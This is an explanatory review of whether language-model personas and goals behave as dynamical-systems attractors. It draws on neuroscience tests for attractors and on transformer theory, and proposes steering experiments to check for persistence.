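# Do language model representations show attractor dynamics that stabilise personas or goals?

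## What an attractor is, and what changes over time in a language model

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, and rolls back there after a nudge. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and neuroscientists have used the idea for more than four decades to explain how a brain circuit can hold a memory.

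More recently, researchers have applied the idea of attractors to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that a model's personas (the characters its responses express) are stable regions, or basins of attraction, in the space of its internal activity. If so, a model pushed out of its usual helpful-assistant character should tend to return to it on its own, and a model that has settled into a malicious character should be hard to move out of it. The same would apply to goals, the outcomes that a model's actions keep working towards. Whether any of this is true depends partly on what counts as the "system", and in a language model there are at least four candidates.

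### The vocabulary, on one equation

A dynamical system has a state, the set of numbers that describes it at one moment, and an update rule that turns the present state into the next one. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow.

A single number is enough to show most of what matters. Take the rule

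x(t+1) = tanh(w·x(t))

where w is a fixed weight and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, leaving small numbers almost alone. One can think of x as the activity of a neuron that excites itself with strength w.

With w = 0.5, the self-excitation is too weak to sustain a nonzero state. A state that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.38, then 0.19, 0.09 and 0.05, and every other starting state also decays to 0. Zero is a fixed point, meaning that the rule maps it to itself, and it is the only attractor here.

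With w = 2, zero is still a fixed point, but it no longer attracts. A state that starts at 0.1 moves through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95 and settles near 0.96. One that starts at −0.1 settles near −0.96. The slope of the rule at a fixed point is the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks in one step. The slope is 2 at 0, so disturbances double there, and about 0.17 at ±0.96, where they shrink roughly sixfold. If the state is pushed from 0.96 down to 0.90, the next two values are 0.947 and 0.956.

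The basin of attraction of a stable point is the set of all starting values that lead to it. In this example, the positive numbers form one basin and the negative numbers form the other. A push from 0.96 to −0.05 crosses the boundary at zero, and the system then moves to −0.96 and stays there. An attractor therefore stabilises a state only against small pushes. After a large enough push, the system settles in the wrong state, and a small push won't bring it back.

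Three more terms need only slight changes to the example.

- **Limit cycle.** With w = −2 the state ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96 for ever. The alternation as a whole is the attractor, though no single state in it is at rest.
- **Line attractor.** Take two numbers, and let each step leave the first unchanged and halve the second. Every start falls onto a line, and each point on the line is a resting place. A push across the line fades; a push along it stays. The balance is delicate: if each step multiplies the first number by 0.99 instead of 1, only 37% of it remains after 100 steps. Khona and Fiete make the same point about neural circuits, where feedback has to cancel decay exactly.
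- **Metastable state.** Add random noise to the w = 2 rule. The state now stays near 0.96 for a long time, until a run of bad luck carries it over the boundary. It looks like an attractor to anyone who does not watch for long enough.

One last variant matters more for language models than the earlier ones. It adds an outside input u to the weak rule, so that x(t+1) = tanh(0.5·x(t) + u). While u = 1, the state sits near 0.90 and returns there after a push. This looks just like the w = 2 case, but when the input is switched off, the state falls to 0.42, 0.21, 0.10 and on towards 0. With w = 2, one step of input starting from 0 is enough to send the state to 0.96, where it remains with no input. The first system has input-driven stability, which lasts only as long as the input does. Khona and Fiete therefore ask that a system be "effectively autonomous" before it is described as having attractors,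 meaning that its inputs should be steady and should not favour one of the candidate states over the others.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and a token's vector at a given layer is its activation there. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampler picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A setting called temperature controls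 how often the sampler picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, known as "greedy" decoding, it always picks the most likely token.

Part of each layer works on each token separately. The other part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. For every token, each layer computes a key, which marks what kind of information is there, and a value, which carries the information, and caches both for later tokens to use. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links to earlier tokens behind a single prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of the information passed along these links concerns things the text does not yet show. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet and a representation of its rhyme word, "rabbit", was already active at the line break.

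For a given model, however, the transcript determines the cache unless somebody has tampered with the activations, so the cache is not an independent memory. When a conversation moves between servers, operators usually discard the cache and rebuild it by running the transcript through the model again. Beckmann and Butlin point out that this reproduces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences.

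Researchers change activations directly, because many properties of a text or a character correspond to directions in activation space, and a property is more strongly present the further an activation lies along its direction. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, and is the closest equivalent in this field to pushing x from 0.96 to 0.90. Adding a direction for an "evil" persona makes the answers malicious, and subtracting it suppresses the malice. One way to find directions is a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally with one recognisable concept per direction.

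### Four processes and their states

"Over time" can mean four different things here, and the textbook definition fits them unequally well.

| Process | State | What produces the next state | Does the definition apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across layers | The vectors of all tokens | The next layer, with its own weights | By analogy |
| Across tokens | The text so far | The same model plus the sampler | Exactly for a fixed-length context; otherwise approximately |
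| Across turns | The conversation | The model plus whoever replies | Approximately if the replies are steady and neutral; otherwise by analogy |
| Across training | The weights | The training algorithm plus new data | Exactly for plain gradient descent on fixed data; otherwise approximately |

**Layers.** Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the forward pass as x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)), with the layer number ℓ in the role of time. The trouble lies in the subscript on f. Every layer has its own weights, so layer 11 may well move a vector that layer 10 would have left alone. And the process stops after somewhere between 6 and about 100 steps, which leaves "eventually" without a meaning. Farid concludes that notions such as attractors need finite-time substitutes here. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, report "attractor-like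 dynamics" in the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but they too concede that transformers lack the inherent dynamics in time that recurrent networks have. (Models that apply the same layers over and over are an exception and can have literal fixed points.)

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) goes further and conjectures that a model's layers act as a contracting map with one attractor set per concept. It bases this on the observation that prompts on one topic, such as the Python programming language, reach similar activations however they are worded. This convergence may be real, but any network that sorts inputs into categories maps many inputs to similar internal states. Convergence across layers during a single prediction also doesn't show whether the model will return to the same region at later tokens.

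**Tokens.** Here the same weights apply at every step, so the fit is much better. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, proves that the cache is an exact internal state: together with the next token, it determines everything the full text would. The paper also shows that if the model keeps only a fixed number of recent tokens, generation is a finite-state Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Under greedy decoding, such a process must end in a cycle, because it eventually revisits a context and then repeats itself. This is a limit cycle in the strict sense, but the result is less informative than it sounds because the theorem allows cycles longer than any text anyone will ever generate. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, so the number of possible contexts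 has more than 4,800 digits.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that the chain formed by sampling text from a model has a unique stationary distribution, so after enough steps, the probability of finding the model in any given context no longer depends on the prompt. Two personas therefore cannot both be permanent in such a chain. At least one must be metastable, meaning that it may last a long time but the chain eventually leaves it. This result may not hold for samplers that rule out unlikely tokens altogether. The number of steps required grows with the context window and may be far more than any real conversation contains, so it is more useful to ask how long a persona lasts and how large a push it can withstand.

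Repetition loops, where a model repeats the same phrase, are a visible example of metastability. In one of Farid's runs, GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.55 fell into two loops and stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens before leaving. Farid also tried three ways of adjusting the sampler to break the loops. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that "the attractor is stored in the context, not in the sampler".

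Real contexts also grow. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, describe a transformer as a recurrent network whose state gains one entry per token. A state that keeps growing never returns to an earlier value, so any claim of a return must be about a summary of the state, such as the last few tokens, the newest activation or a persona score. How much information a summary loses is partly an empirical question. Oren and colleagues found that models with about 7 billion parameters predicted book text nearly as well with an eighth of the cache that holds this state, but needed half of it to answer questions about scientific papers.

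A summary can also mislead. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly altered the embedded prompt of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared its greedy output with the unaltered run. Typically, both runs chose identical tokens at first, and the distance between their activations shrank. Then one token differed and the distance jumped. Measuring only the first stretch would have suggested a recovery, although the disturbance was still there. The shrinking is also weak evidence of an attractor because both runs were receiving the same tokens, as in the example of the weak tanh rule with a constant input.

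**Turns.** In a conversation, another party writes part of the state. Pakniyat treats the result of a tool call, such as a web search, as an external jump that changes the context all at once, and a user's message has the same form. These inputs are seldom steady or neutral in the sense that Khona and Fiete require. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, normally stays in the context at every turn, and most users address an assistant as an assistant. Both push the model towards the persona whose stability is being assessed.

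*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a long-running agent on the chat service Discord that lost part of that support when the system-level instruction that made it "Paul" disappeared. The conversation still represented the character, but when the agent replied to an ordinary greeting, it treated Paul as someone else. The conversation alone did not sustain the persona in this case, though one incident proves little in general.

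Stability also depends on how much text the software keeps between steps. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed the OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, injected foreign text partway through, and measured how often a run left its original cluster of similar texts and was still outside it at the end. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token injection did this in about 36% of runs. When the loop kept everything, the figure was around 50%, rising to 75–80% with 1,500 tokens. In the bounded loop, the injected text had usually dropped out of the context before the final measurement. The weights were the same throughout, so any stability the runs had depended on the memory rule as well as the model. Even without an injection, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

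During **training**, the weights are the state. In the simplest form, each step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, which moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With fixed data, this is a standard dynamical system, and a minimum of the error can be an attractor if the steps are small enough. Real training draws new data at each step and changes the step size over time, so the definition holds only approximately.

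Generating text never changes the weights. Khona and Fiete describe the same distinction in the brain, where connection strengths count as fixed parameters over seconds and as variables over longer periods. In the tanh example, training corresponds to changing w. If w falls from 2 to 0.5, the stable points at ±0.96 move towards zero and disappear when w reaches 1, however strongly they attracted x before. A persona that withstands any amount of argument within a conversation may therefore still change with a little further training.

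### The question

If someone disturbs a model's persona or goal, for example by steering its activations for twenty tokens, and then stops, does anything inside the model restore it, or does the context keep specifying it?

The two are harder to tell apart than the strong and weak tanh rules, because a transformer attends to its context again at every token. After steering stops, the altered keys and values remain in the cache, and the words the model wrote while steered remain in the transcript. Rebuilding the cache from the transcript removes the altered keys and values but keeps those words. The system prompt and earlier turns are also still there, so a model that goes back to behaving like an assistant may only be responding to them.

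Text that the model wrote seems to be part of its state across tokens, so whatever persists through that text is internal. A persona that keeps producing the kind of text that sustains it would therefore be a real attractor of the token process, or at least a metastable state. Text that an operator or user wrote is input that someone else can change, so persisting through it does not make a persona internal.

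The default assistant persona complicates this picture because developers train it into the weights, so it appears even when the context is almost empty. In the example, it corresponds to the weak rule with a permanent input, x(t+1) = tanh(0.5·x(t) + 1), where the 1 is now part of the rule. This system has only one attractor, near 0.90, and returns to it after any push. The hypothesis that a model could become stuck in a malicious persona requires at least two attractors, so that a push can move the model from one basin to another.

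## How neuroscientists test for attractors

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as stable patterns of activity, which gave neuroscientists a model with more than one attractor. Every neuron in the network connects to every other, and learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together.

Five neurons are enough to show how it works. Each neuron i has a state s_i, which is +1 (on) or −1 (off), and p_i is its state in the pattern to store. Learning sets the weight between neurons i and j to w_ij = p_i·p_j, which is +1 if their states in the pattern match and −1 if they differ. The neurons then update in turn. Each one multiplies the states of the other four by its weights to them, adds up the results, and turns on if the sum is positive or off if it is negative. If one neuron starts in the wrong state, the inputs from all four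 others favour the correct state, so it switches. Each correct neuron gets three inputs that favour its current state and one that opposes it, so it stays as it is, and the network recovers the whole pattern.

Hopfield showed that such a network has an energy, summed over all pairs of different neurons, that no update ever increases:

E = −½ Σ w_ij·s_i·s_j

The energy is −10 for the stored pattern, −2 with one neuron wrong and +2 with two wrong, and the network settles into the stored pattern from either of those last two states. With three wrong, it settles into the pattern's mirror image, where all five neurons are reversed and the energy is again −10. The network therefore has two basins, and which one it starts in depends on how many neurons are wrong. Rolls (2021), in *Attractor cortical neurodynamics, schizophrenia, and depression*, gives the version for firing rates, which measures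 each neuron against the average. The picture of an energy landscape with valleys depends on symmetric weights, meaning that neuron i affects j exactly as much as j affects i. Khona and Fiete point out that large networks with strong asymmetric weights typically cycle or behave chaotically.

An attractor model can work even if the brain doesn't use it. Many researchers expected to find something like a Hopfield network in CA3, a part of the hippocampus with many connections among its own neurons. Rennó-Costa, Lisman and Verschure (2014) report in *A Signature of Attractor Dynamics in the CA3 Region of the Hippocampus* that the experimental results were ambiguous enough for some to conclude CA3 was not an attractor network. Khona and Fiete find the evidence for brain circuits with many separate attractors less direct than the evidence for circuits with continuous ones, such as lines and rings.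 A set of distinct personas would be separate attractors, the less well-established kind.

### The criteria in Khona and Fiete's review

Khona and Fiete list five predictions of attractor models. The system's states should lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. After a perturbation, activity should quickly return to that set. The set should stay the same over time, across environments and behaviours, and after the removal of any input that favours particular states. In circuits that keep a running total of some signal, such as turning speed, equal distances along the set should correspond to equal changes in that total. Finally, the wiring should have a matching structure, although Khona and Fiete treat anatomy as supporting evidence, neither necessary nor sufficient.

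Khona and Fiete consider low dimensionality and return after a push necessary, but not sufficient, to establish an attractor. For example, a relay of 1,000 neurons with no connections among themselves could copy a two-number signal from elsewhere. Their activity would occupy only two dimensions, and if an experimenter disturbed them at random, the next copy of the signal would erase the disturbance. The relay would pass both tests without having an attractor, but its orderly activity should disappear when the signal stops. Khona and Fiete therefore regard invariance as indispensable.

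### Seven tests

In practice, an experimenter can break the case for an attractor into seven tests.

1. The same small set of states recurs. Beer and Barak (2024), in *Revealing and reshaping attractor dynamics in large networks of cortical neurons*, followed the spontaneous bursts of cultured cortical networks and found a vocabulary of repeating patterns. When they repeatedly stimulated a pattern, it vanished from the spontaneous vocabulary, yet the stimulation still evoked it reliably. A catalogue of the states that a system visits on its own may therefore be incomplete.

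2. Activity converges from different starts. In one task, a mouse receives a cue for one of two responses and has to wait about a second before responding. Khona and Fiete describe how activity in a premotor area moves towards one of two end states during the wait. The end states are similar whichever sense the cue came through.

3. Activity returns after a small push. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, pushed activity in the mouse hypothalamus away from a line of stable states, and it relaxed back to near the point it had left.

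4. The state persists once the input is gone. The circuit that holds the eyes still receives a brief command for each eye movement and then keeps firing at a new level, even in the dark. When researchers weakened the feedback between its neurons with drugs, the level leaked away faster, which ties the persistence to the feedback.

5. Relations between cells survive changes of condition, including sleep. Grid cells each fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about. Rescaling a familiar enclosure distorts the map of each cell, but cells with the same spacing keep their positions relative to one another, and pairs that fire together in the waking animal also do so in sleep.

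6. A large enough push switches the state for good. In the premotor area of the waiting mouse, the circuit corrects some disturbances, but others send activity to the opposite end state, and the mouse then makes the wrong response. "For good" here means until the end of the trial.

7. The dynamics arise inside the circuit. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, overwrote a fly's internal compass reading with an artificial one, which the circuit then maintained.

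The grid-cell test examines the relations between cells rather than what any one cell represents. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, simulated a network of about 10,000 neurons that produced the regular firing maps from speed and direction alone. In competing models, each cell produces its own regular map by combining two rhythms, without input from its neighbours, so a regular map can't be used to tell the two kinds of model apart. In the network model, the connections hold the cells in fixed relations, which should persist even when the maps change.

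*One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* (2024) reports recordings from 68,484 neurons, 15,342 of them classified as grid cells, in mice that ran through virtual tracks, with some stretches in complete darkness. Grid cells with the same spacing kept their relations to one another over long distances. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) found that the joint activity of such a group lies on a surface shaped like a doughnut. By contrast, the relations between place cells, which fire at particular locations, change from one environment to another and do not last through long periods of sleep.

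### Pushing along a line and across it

The experiment by Vinograd and colleagues is probably the closest precedent for steering experiments on language models, because the researchers used a fitted model of the dynamics to choose the direction of each push. They studied neurons in the hypothalamus that contribute to aggression. In earlier recordings, activity there had seemed to move along a line as a mouse became more aggressive. The cause could have been a line attractor or a slowly rising signal from another region that the neurons were following.

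The microscope required the mouse's head to stay fixed, so the mouse could not fight. The researchers had it watch other mice fight instead, because many of the same neurons respond in both cases. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line were the same for fighting and watching. The team recorded each mouse's neurons as it watched a fight and fitted a statistical model to the activity. The model had a slow dimension along the line and a fast one across it. The team then took the fighting mice away, which removed the obvious input, and used light to activate five neurons at a time. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

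When the five neurons belonged to the slow dimension, activity averaged across eight mice rose with each pulse and decayed only partly before the next, climbing in steps until it levelled off after the third. When the neurons belonged to the fast dimension, tested in seven mice, activity jumped and then fell back before the next pulse. The researchers also moved activity along the line and then pushed it sideways. It returned to its new position on the line, not to the original baseline, which could not happen in a system with a single resting point. Activating randomly chosen neurons moved activity along neither dimension, so stimulation alone did not explain the effect.

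The line is only approximately stable. The measured time constants, the times for activity to fall to 37% of its starting level, were about 50 to 200 seconds. A circuit like this keeps between 67% and 90% of a push after 20 seconds, so the effect can easily look permanent unless it is measured for longer.

Vinograd and colleagues also looked for the feedback that sustains the activity by stimulating single neurons and measuring the response in others. About 36% of the pairs within the slow group showed a stronger effect than any pair linking the slow group to the fast one. Across eight mice, this coupling accounted for most of the variation in how slowly the activity decayed (r² = 0.87). It was unrelated to how fast activity rose while the mouse watched a fight, so outside input may drive the rise even though local feedback sustains the activity. The sample is small, but the result connects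 stability to a mechanism, which recordings alone could not have done. In the team's simulations, signals lasting about 20 seconds could sustain the activity for long enough, but ordinary fast connections could not. Part of the memory may therefore be stored in slow chemical processes that do not appear in the recorded activity.

### Overwriting a fly's compass

The fly experiment shows how to test whether a circuit generates its own stability. A fruit fly's compass neurons form a ring. The active ones make up a single "bump" about 90° wide, whose position follows the fly's heading. Kim and colleagues imaged the ring while tethered flies flew in front of a screen. The bump tracked the visual scene and remained when the screen went dark. By itself, this is weak evidence that the ring sustains the bump, since the compass neurons could be copying a bump held somewhere else.

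The researchers then used a laser to excite a small part of the ring away from the existing bump. A new bump formed there, and the old one faded away. After they switched the laser off, the artificial bump settled to the size of a natural one, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the compass neurons had only reflected activity in another circuit, that circuit would have restored the old heading as soon as the laser stopped. Kim and colleagues conclude that the neurons are an important component of the ring attractor, though they expect other cell types to take part.

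They also tested why only one bump survives. They excited one spot at a fixed strength and a second spot at increasing strength, and once the second was strong enough, it always suppressed the first. A system that only relayed its inputs would show both. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, count locking onto one of two competing stimuli as a signature of a ring attractor.

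In the dark, the artificial bump drifted gradually to neighbouring positions, which fits a continuous ring attractor. If there were a set of separate attractors, the bump should have jumped suddenly to distant positions.

### When the input does the stabilising

The main confound in all of this work is that neural activity can be stable because of its input rather than because of an attractor. For this reason, it is still disputed whether several well-known brain regions contain attractors. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and their spontaneous activity in sleep resembles those responses, as expected of a ring attractor. But a ring attractor changes state slowly, and vision has to respond quickly, so Khona and Fiete lean towards models in which incoming signals dominate.

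Even when neural activity returns to its path after a perturbation, an attractor may not be the cause. Fernando and Guitchounts, who borrow their approach to language models from perturbation experiments, cite motor cortex as a case of attractor-like dynamics because its activity jumps back to its path after a pulse of light. Khona and Fiete leave open whether motor cortex has attractor dynamics. Other perturbation experiments suggest that input from the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, drives the path during skilled movements. Activity might then return because the thalamus keeps sending the same input.

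Clusters in recorded activity are even weaker evidence. If an animal performs only two movements while researchers record, its brain activity will probably form two clusters, and a wider range of behaviour might fill the space between them. Miller (2016) warns in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* that sparse recordings can fit several kinds of dynamical process. Clusters also don't show what happens after a disturbance.

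Persistent activity is also an imperfect test for attractors. Place cells keep firing in the dark and for a short while after an animal falls asleep, but the relations between them break down later in sleep. Noise can make even a true attractor state metastable, so Rolls measures stability as the average time a system stays in a basin. In a simulated network of 500 neurons, a half-second cue could trigger firing that lasted to the end of a three-second trial, but noise ended it early in some trials. Lowering one kind of excitatory conductance by 4.5% made early endings more common. One trial is therefore weak evidence for or against an attractor.

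Experimenters often cannot remove the input, so residual-dynamics analysis tries to separate input from feedback using recordings alone. The researcher averages the activity over many trials of the same condition and subtracts that average from each trial, which removes any input that was the same on every trial. What remains, called the residuals, acts as a set of small natural pushes, and the researcher estimates the factor by which they grow or shrink from one moment to the next.

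At the stable states of the tanh rules from the previous section, the strong rule (w = 2) multiplies deviations by about 0.17 per step and the weak rule with a constant input of 1 by about 0.10, so a factor below 1 does not distinguish them. The rules differ near zero, where the strong rule doubles deviations, while the weak rule at least halves them everywhere, whatever the input. Two attractors must have an unstable region between them, which an experimenter who records only settled states will miss. In macaques choosing between two eye movements, residuals in the prefrontal cortex shrank throughout the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the prefrontal cortex making the choice on its own by settling into one of two basins.

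The analysis fails when the input also varies from trial to trial and does so slowly. Suppose a circuit halves its own deviations at each step, but the fluctuations in its input keep 90% of their size. The estimated factor is then

(0.5 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.97

and a disturbance that really halves in one step seems to need about 20. A circuit with no feedback at all would yield a factor of 0.9, taken entirely from its input. The context of a language model is a very slowly changing input of this kind. Two conversations that diverge early keep different transcripts from then on, so their activations may stay apart even if nothing inside the model holds them there.

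### The same tests on a language model

Language models are in some ways much easier to study than brains. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) reports that nobody has yet been able to measure the wiring of the cells that track head direction in mammals. In an open language model, every weight and activation is available. An experimenter can also run the same prompt twice, with and without a perturbation, and keep everything else fixed, which is impossible with a live animal.

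Removing the input is harder because a model has nothing like sleep. The nearest substitute is to let it write from an almost empty context. Steering also leaves traces in both the text and the cache, and an experimenter has to separate their effects. Rebuilding the cache from the steered text with steering off tests the text alone. To test the cache alone, the experimenter steers the model while feeding it the text of an unsteered run, then stops steering and lets it write freely. If only the text has a lasting effect, the persona persists through the text, and the next step is to test whether the same text has that effect when a user pastes it in.

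Invariance is also weaker evidence for attractors in language models than in the brain. The same weights process every text, so two persona directions may keep the same relation across contexts without any feedback between successive tokens. Tests that disturb the model and then track it over time therefore matter more.

The experiments in the table test for attractors across generated tokens and conversation turns. Across layers, one can test only whether activations converge and what happens to a push up to the last layer. Across training, the push would be a change to the weights, and the recovery would have to come from further training. A "persona score" is any measure of how strongly a persona is present, such as the position of an activation along a persona direction. Each experiment needs a control with a random push of the same size, as in the mouse study, and a fixed number of tokens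 or turns over which to judge persistence.

| Test | Experiment on a language model | What else could give a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| The same small set of states recurs | Sample long outputs from many unrelated prompts without a system prompt, and see whether persona scores gather around a few values | The prompts themselves fall into groups |
| Activity converges from different starts | Begin conversations in different personas, give them all the same neutral replies, and track the distance between them | Identical replies make any two runs more alike |
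| Activity returns after a small push | Steer for 20 tokens, stop, and compare with an unsteered run of the same prompt | The system prompt and earlier turns still specify the persona |
| The state persists once the input is gone | Set up a persona with a system prompt, delete the prompt, rebuild the cache and continue | User messages still address the model in that role |
| Relations survive changes of condition | Compare how persona scores vary together across languages, tasks and nearly empty contexts | The same weights process every context |
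| A large enough push switches the state for good | Raise the strength or length of steering in small steps, and look for a threshold beyond which the new persona stays | The effect grows smoothly with the amount of steered text, and a coarse measure makes it look like a switch |
| The dynamics arise inside the system | After a switch, replace the user's turns with neutral ones and remove the system prompt, leaving only what the model wrote | The model's text quotes or paraphrases the instructions that the experimenter removed |

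## What the mathematics of transformers predicts

Theory offers three reasons to expect attractors in a transformer. The tokens of a prompt may drift together, attention may pull a vector towards a stored pattern, or the layers may carry every prompt about one concept to the same place. All three arguments concern what happens inside the model rather than over a conversation, and each simplifies the model heavily. They are easiest to check in a small family of models that run the same layers repeatedly, because researchers can look for a fixed point directly.

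### Tokens that attract one another

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a prompt as particles on a sphere. Each particle is a token's vector, rescaled to length 1, and depth in the network plays the role of time. Token i moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i( Σ_j a_ij·x_j ), where a_ij = exp(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) / Σ_k exp(β⟨x_i, x_k⟩)

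Here ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is the similarity of two tokens, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The attention weights a_ij add up to 1 and are larger for more similar tokens, and β sets how strongly they depend on similarity. P_i removes any movement that would take the token off the sphere. Each token therefore moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, in which the tokens most similar to it have the largest weights.

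This simplified model leaves out much of a real one. Attention normally uses three learned matrices (query, key and value), but here all three are the identity at every depth, so they change nothing. The simplified model also has one attention head instead of many, and it lacks the feed-forward part of each layer, which works on each token separately. Every token attends to every other, whereas in a chatbot tokens attend only to earlier ones.

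Under these assumptions, all the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, for any β ≥ 0 in three or more dimensions. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) outlines the proof. An energy function increases as the tokens move, and every resting arrangement except the fully merged one has a direction in which the energy increases further, so the tokens fail to merge from only a negligible set of starting arrangements.

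The merged state is an attractor in the textbook sense, because tokens separated by a small push come back together exponentially fast. But a push that moves all the tokens the same way persists, so the state resembles a line attractor more than a single resting point. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), by the same team, found that the initial tokens determine where clusters form. Different prompts can therefore end up in different places, whereas a persona would need many different prompts to end up in the same place.

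The final merger can take a very long time. With β = 9 and only two tokens, each token's attention weight on the other is about 29% if their similarity is 0.9, but about 0.01% if they are perpendicular. Nearby tokens therefore cluster quickly, while separate clusters barely attract each other and so merge slowly. Geshkovski and colleagues saw these two stages in simulations. A network with a few dozen layers may well stop during the first stage, in which case its clusters would be metastable states.

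*Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) had already proved a more extreme result for attention without a residual stream or feed-forward layers. The token vectors lose rank doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Rank is the number of independent directions the vectors span, so at rank 1 they all lie along one line.

Collapse, the one attractor that the particle theory guarantees, can also ruin a real training run, so a useful model has to avoid it. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats some of its layers. The first attempt stalled because the model computed almost the same vector for every token in a sequence. The model made good use of the repetition only after two more attempts,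 with changes to the normalisation and a lower learning rate.

### Clusters in GPT-2 and ALBERT

The LessWrong post *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* reports tests on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT. ALBERT suits the theory best because every layer uses the same weights. The experimenters used eight texts, including a Wikipedia article, Python code and part of the *Iliad*, as well as a control of repeated full stops. At each layer, they measured the share of token pairs with a similarity above 0.9.

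| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Trained | Reaches about 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | Trained | About 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 large | Random | About 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base, usual 12 passes | Trained | About 0 |
| ALBERT-base, extended depth | Trained | About 1.0 |
| ALBERT-base | Random | 1.0 by about the third pass |
| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 passes | Trained | Below about 0.30 |

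The post concludes that the architecture drives tokens together and that training counteracts this. Results from the two models with random controls, GPT-2 large and ALBERT-base, support that interpretation, as do the energy results. The convergence proof depends on the energy rising steadily from layer to layer. With random weights it generally did rise, but in every trained model it fell at some point, so the trained models don't meet the proof's condition.

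It is unclear how general the resistance to clustering is. Trained GPT-2 small ends up more clustered than GPT-2 large with random weights, and there was no GPT-2 small with random weights to compare it with.

The experimenters also measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions the token vectors spread across, which fell to about 1.6 in GPT-2 small. This drop is weaker evidence of clustering than it seems, because a few very large activations could cause it even if most tokens stayed apart. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage in ordinary transformers where such activations sharply reduce the entropy of the residual stream, and effective rank is calculated from an entropy of this kind.

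Overall, trained models do seem to have groups of similar tokens that last for several layers. But all these measurements come from undisturbed runs.

### Attention as memory retrieval

Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, arrived at attractors by a different route. They built a version of the Hopfield network with continuous states and found that its update rule has the same form as attention. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns and ξ is the current state, one update is

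ξ_new = X·softmax(β·Xᵀξ)

The product Xᵀξ scores how well the state ξ matches each pattern in X. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by X gives the weighted average of the patterns. Repeated updates never raise the network's energy, so the state settles.

Two perpendicular patterns of length 1 are enough to show what it settles into. Let m be the weight on the first pattern minus the weight on the second. The rule becomes

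m_new = tanh(β·m/2)

which is the equation of the self-exciting neuron with w = β/2. When β is 1, every start leads to m = 0, an equal blend of the two patterns. When β is 4, there are two attractors, at m = ±0.96, where the state is 98% one pattern and 2% the other. With more patterns, Ramsauer and colleagues found three kinds of stable point: an average of all the patterns, an average of a similar subset, and a state close to a single pattern.

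In a transformer, the current token's query is the state, and the keys of the tokens it can attend to are the stored patterns. Attention retrieves a blend of the matching tokens' values. Each layer performs only one update, and the next layer has different weights and therefore different patterns. One update may be enough. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a single update almost completes the retrieval if the patterns are far enough apart. With β at 20, one update takes m from 0.3 to 0.995, but with β at 4, it only takes m from 0.1 to 0.20.

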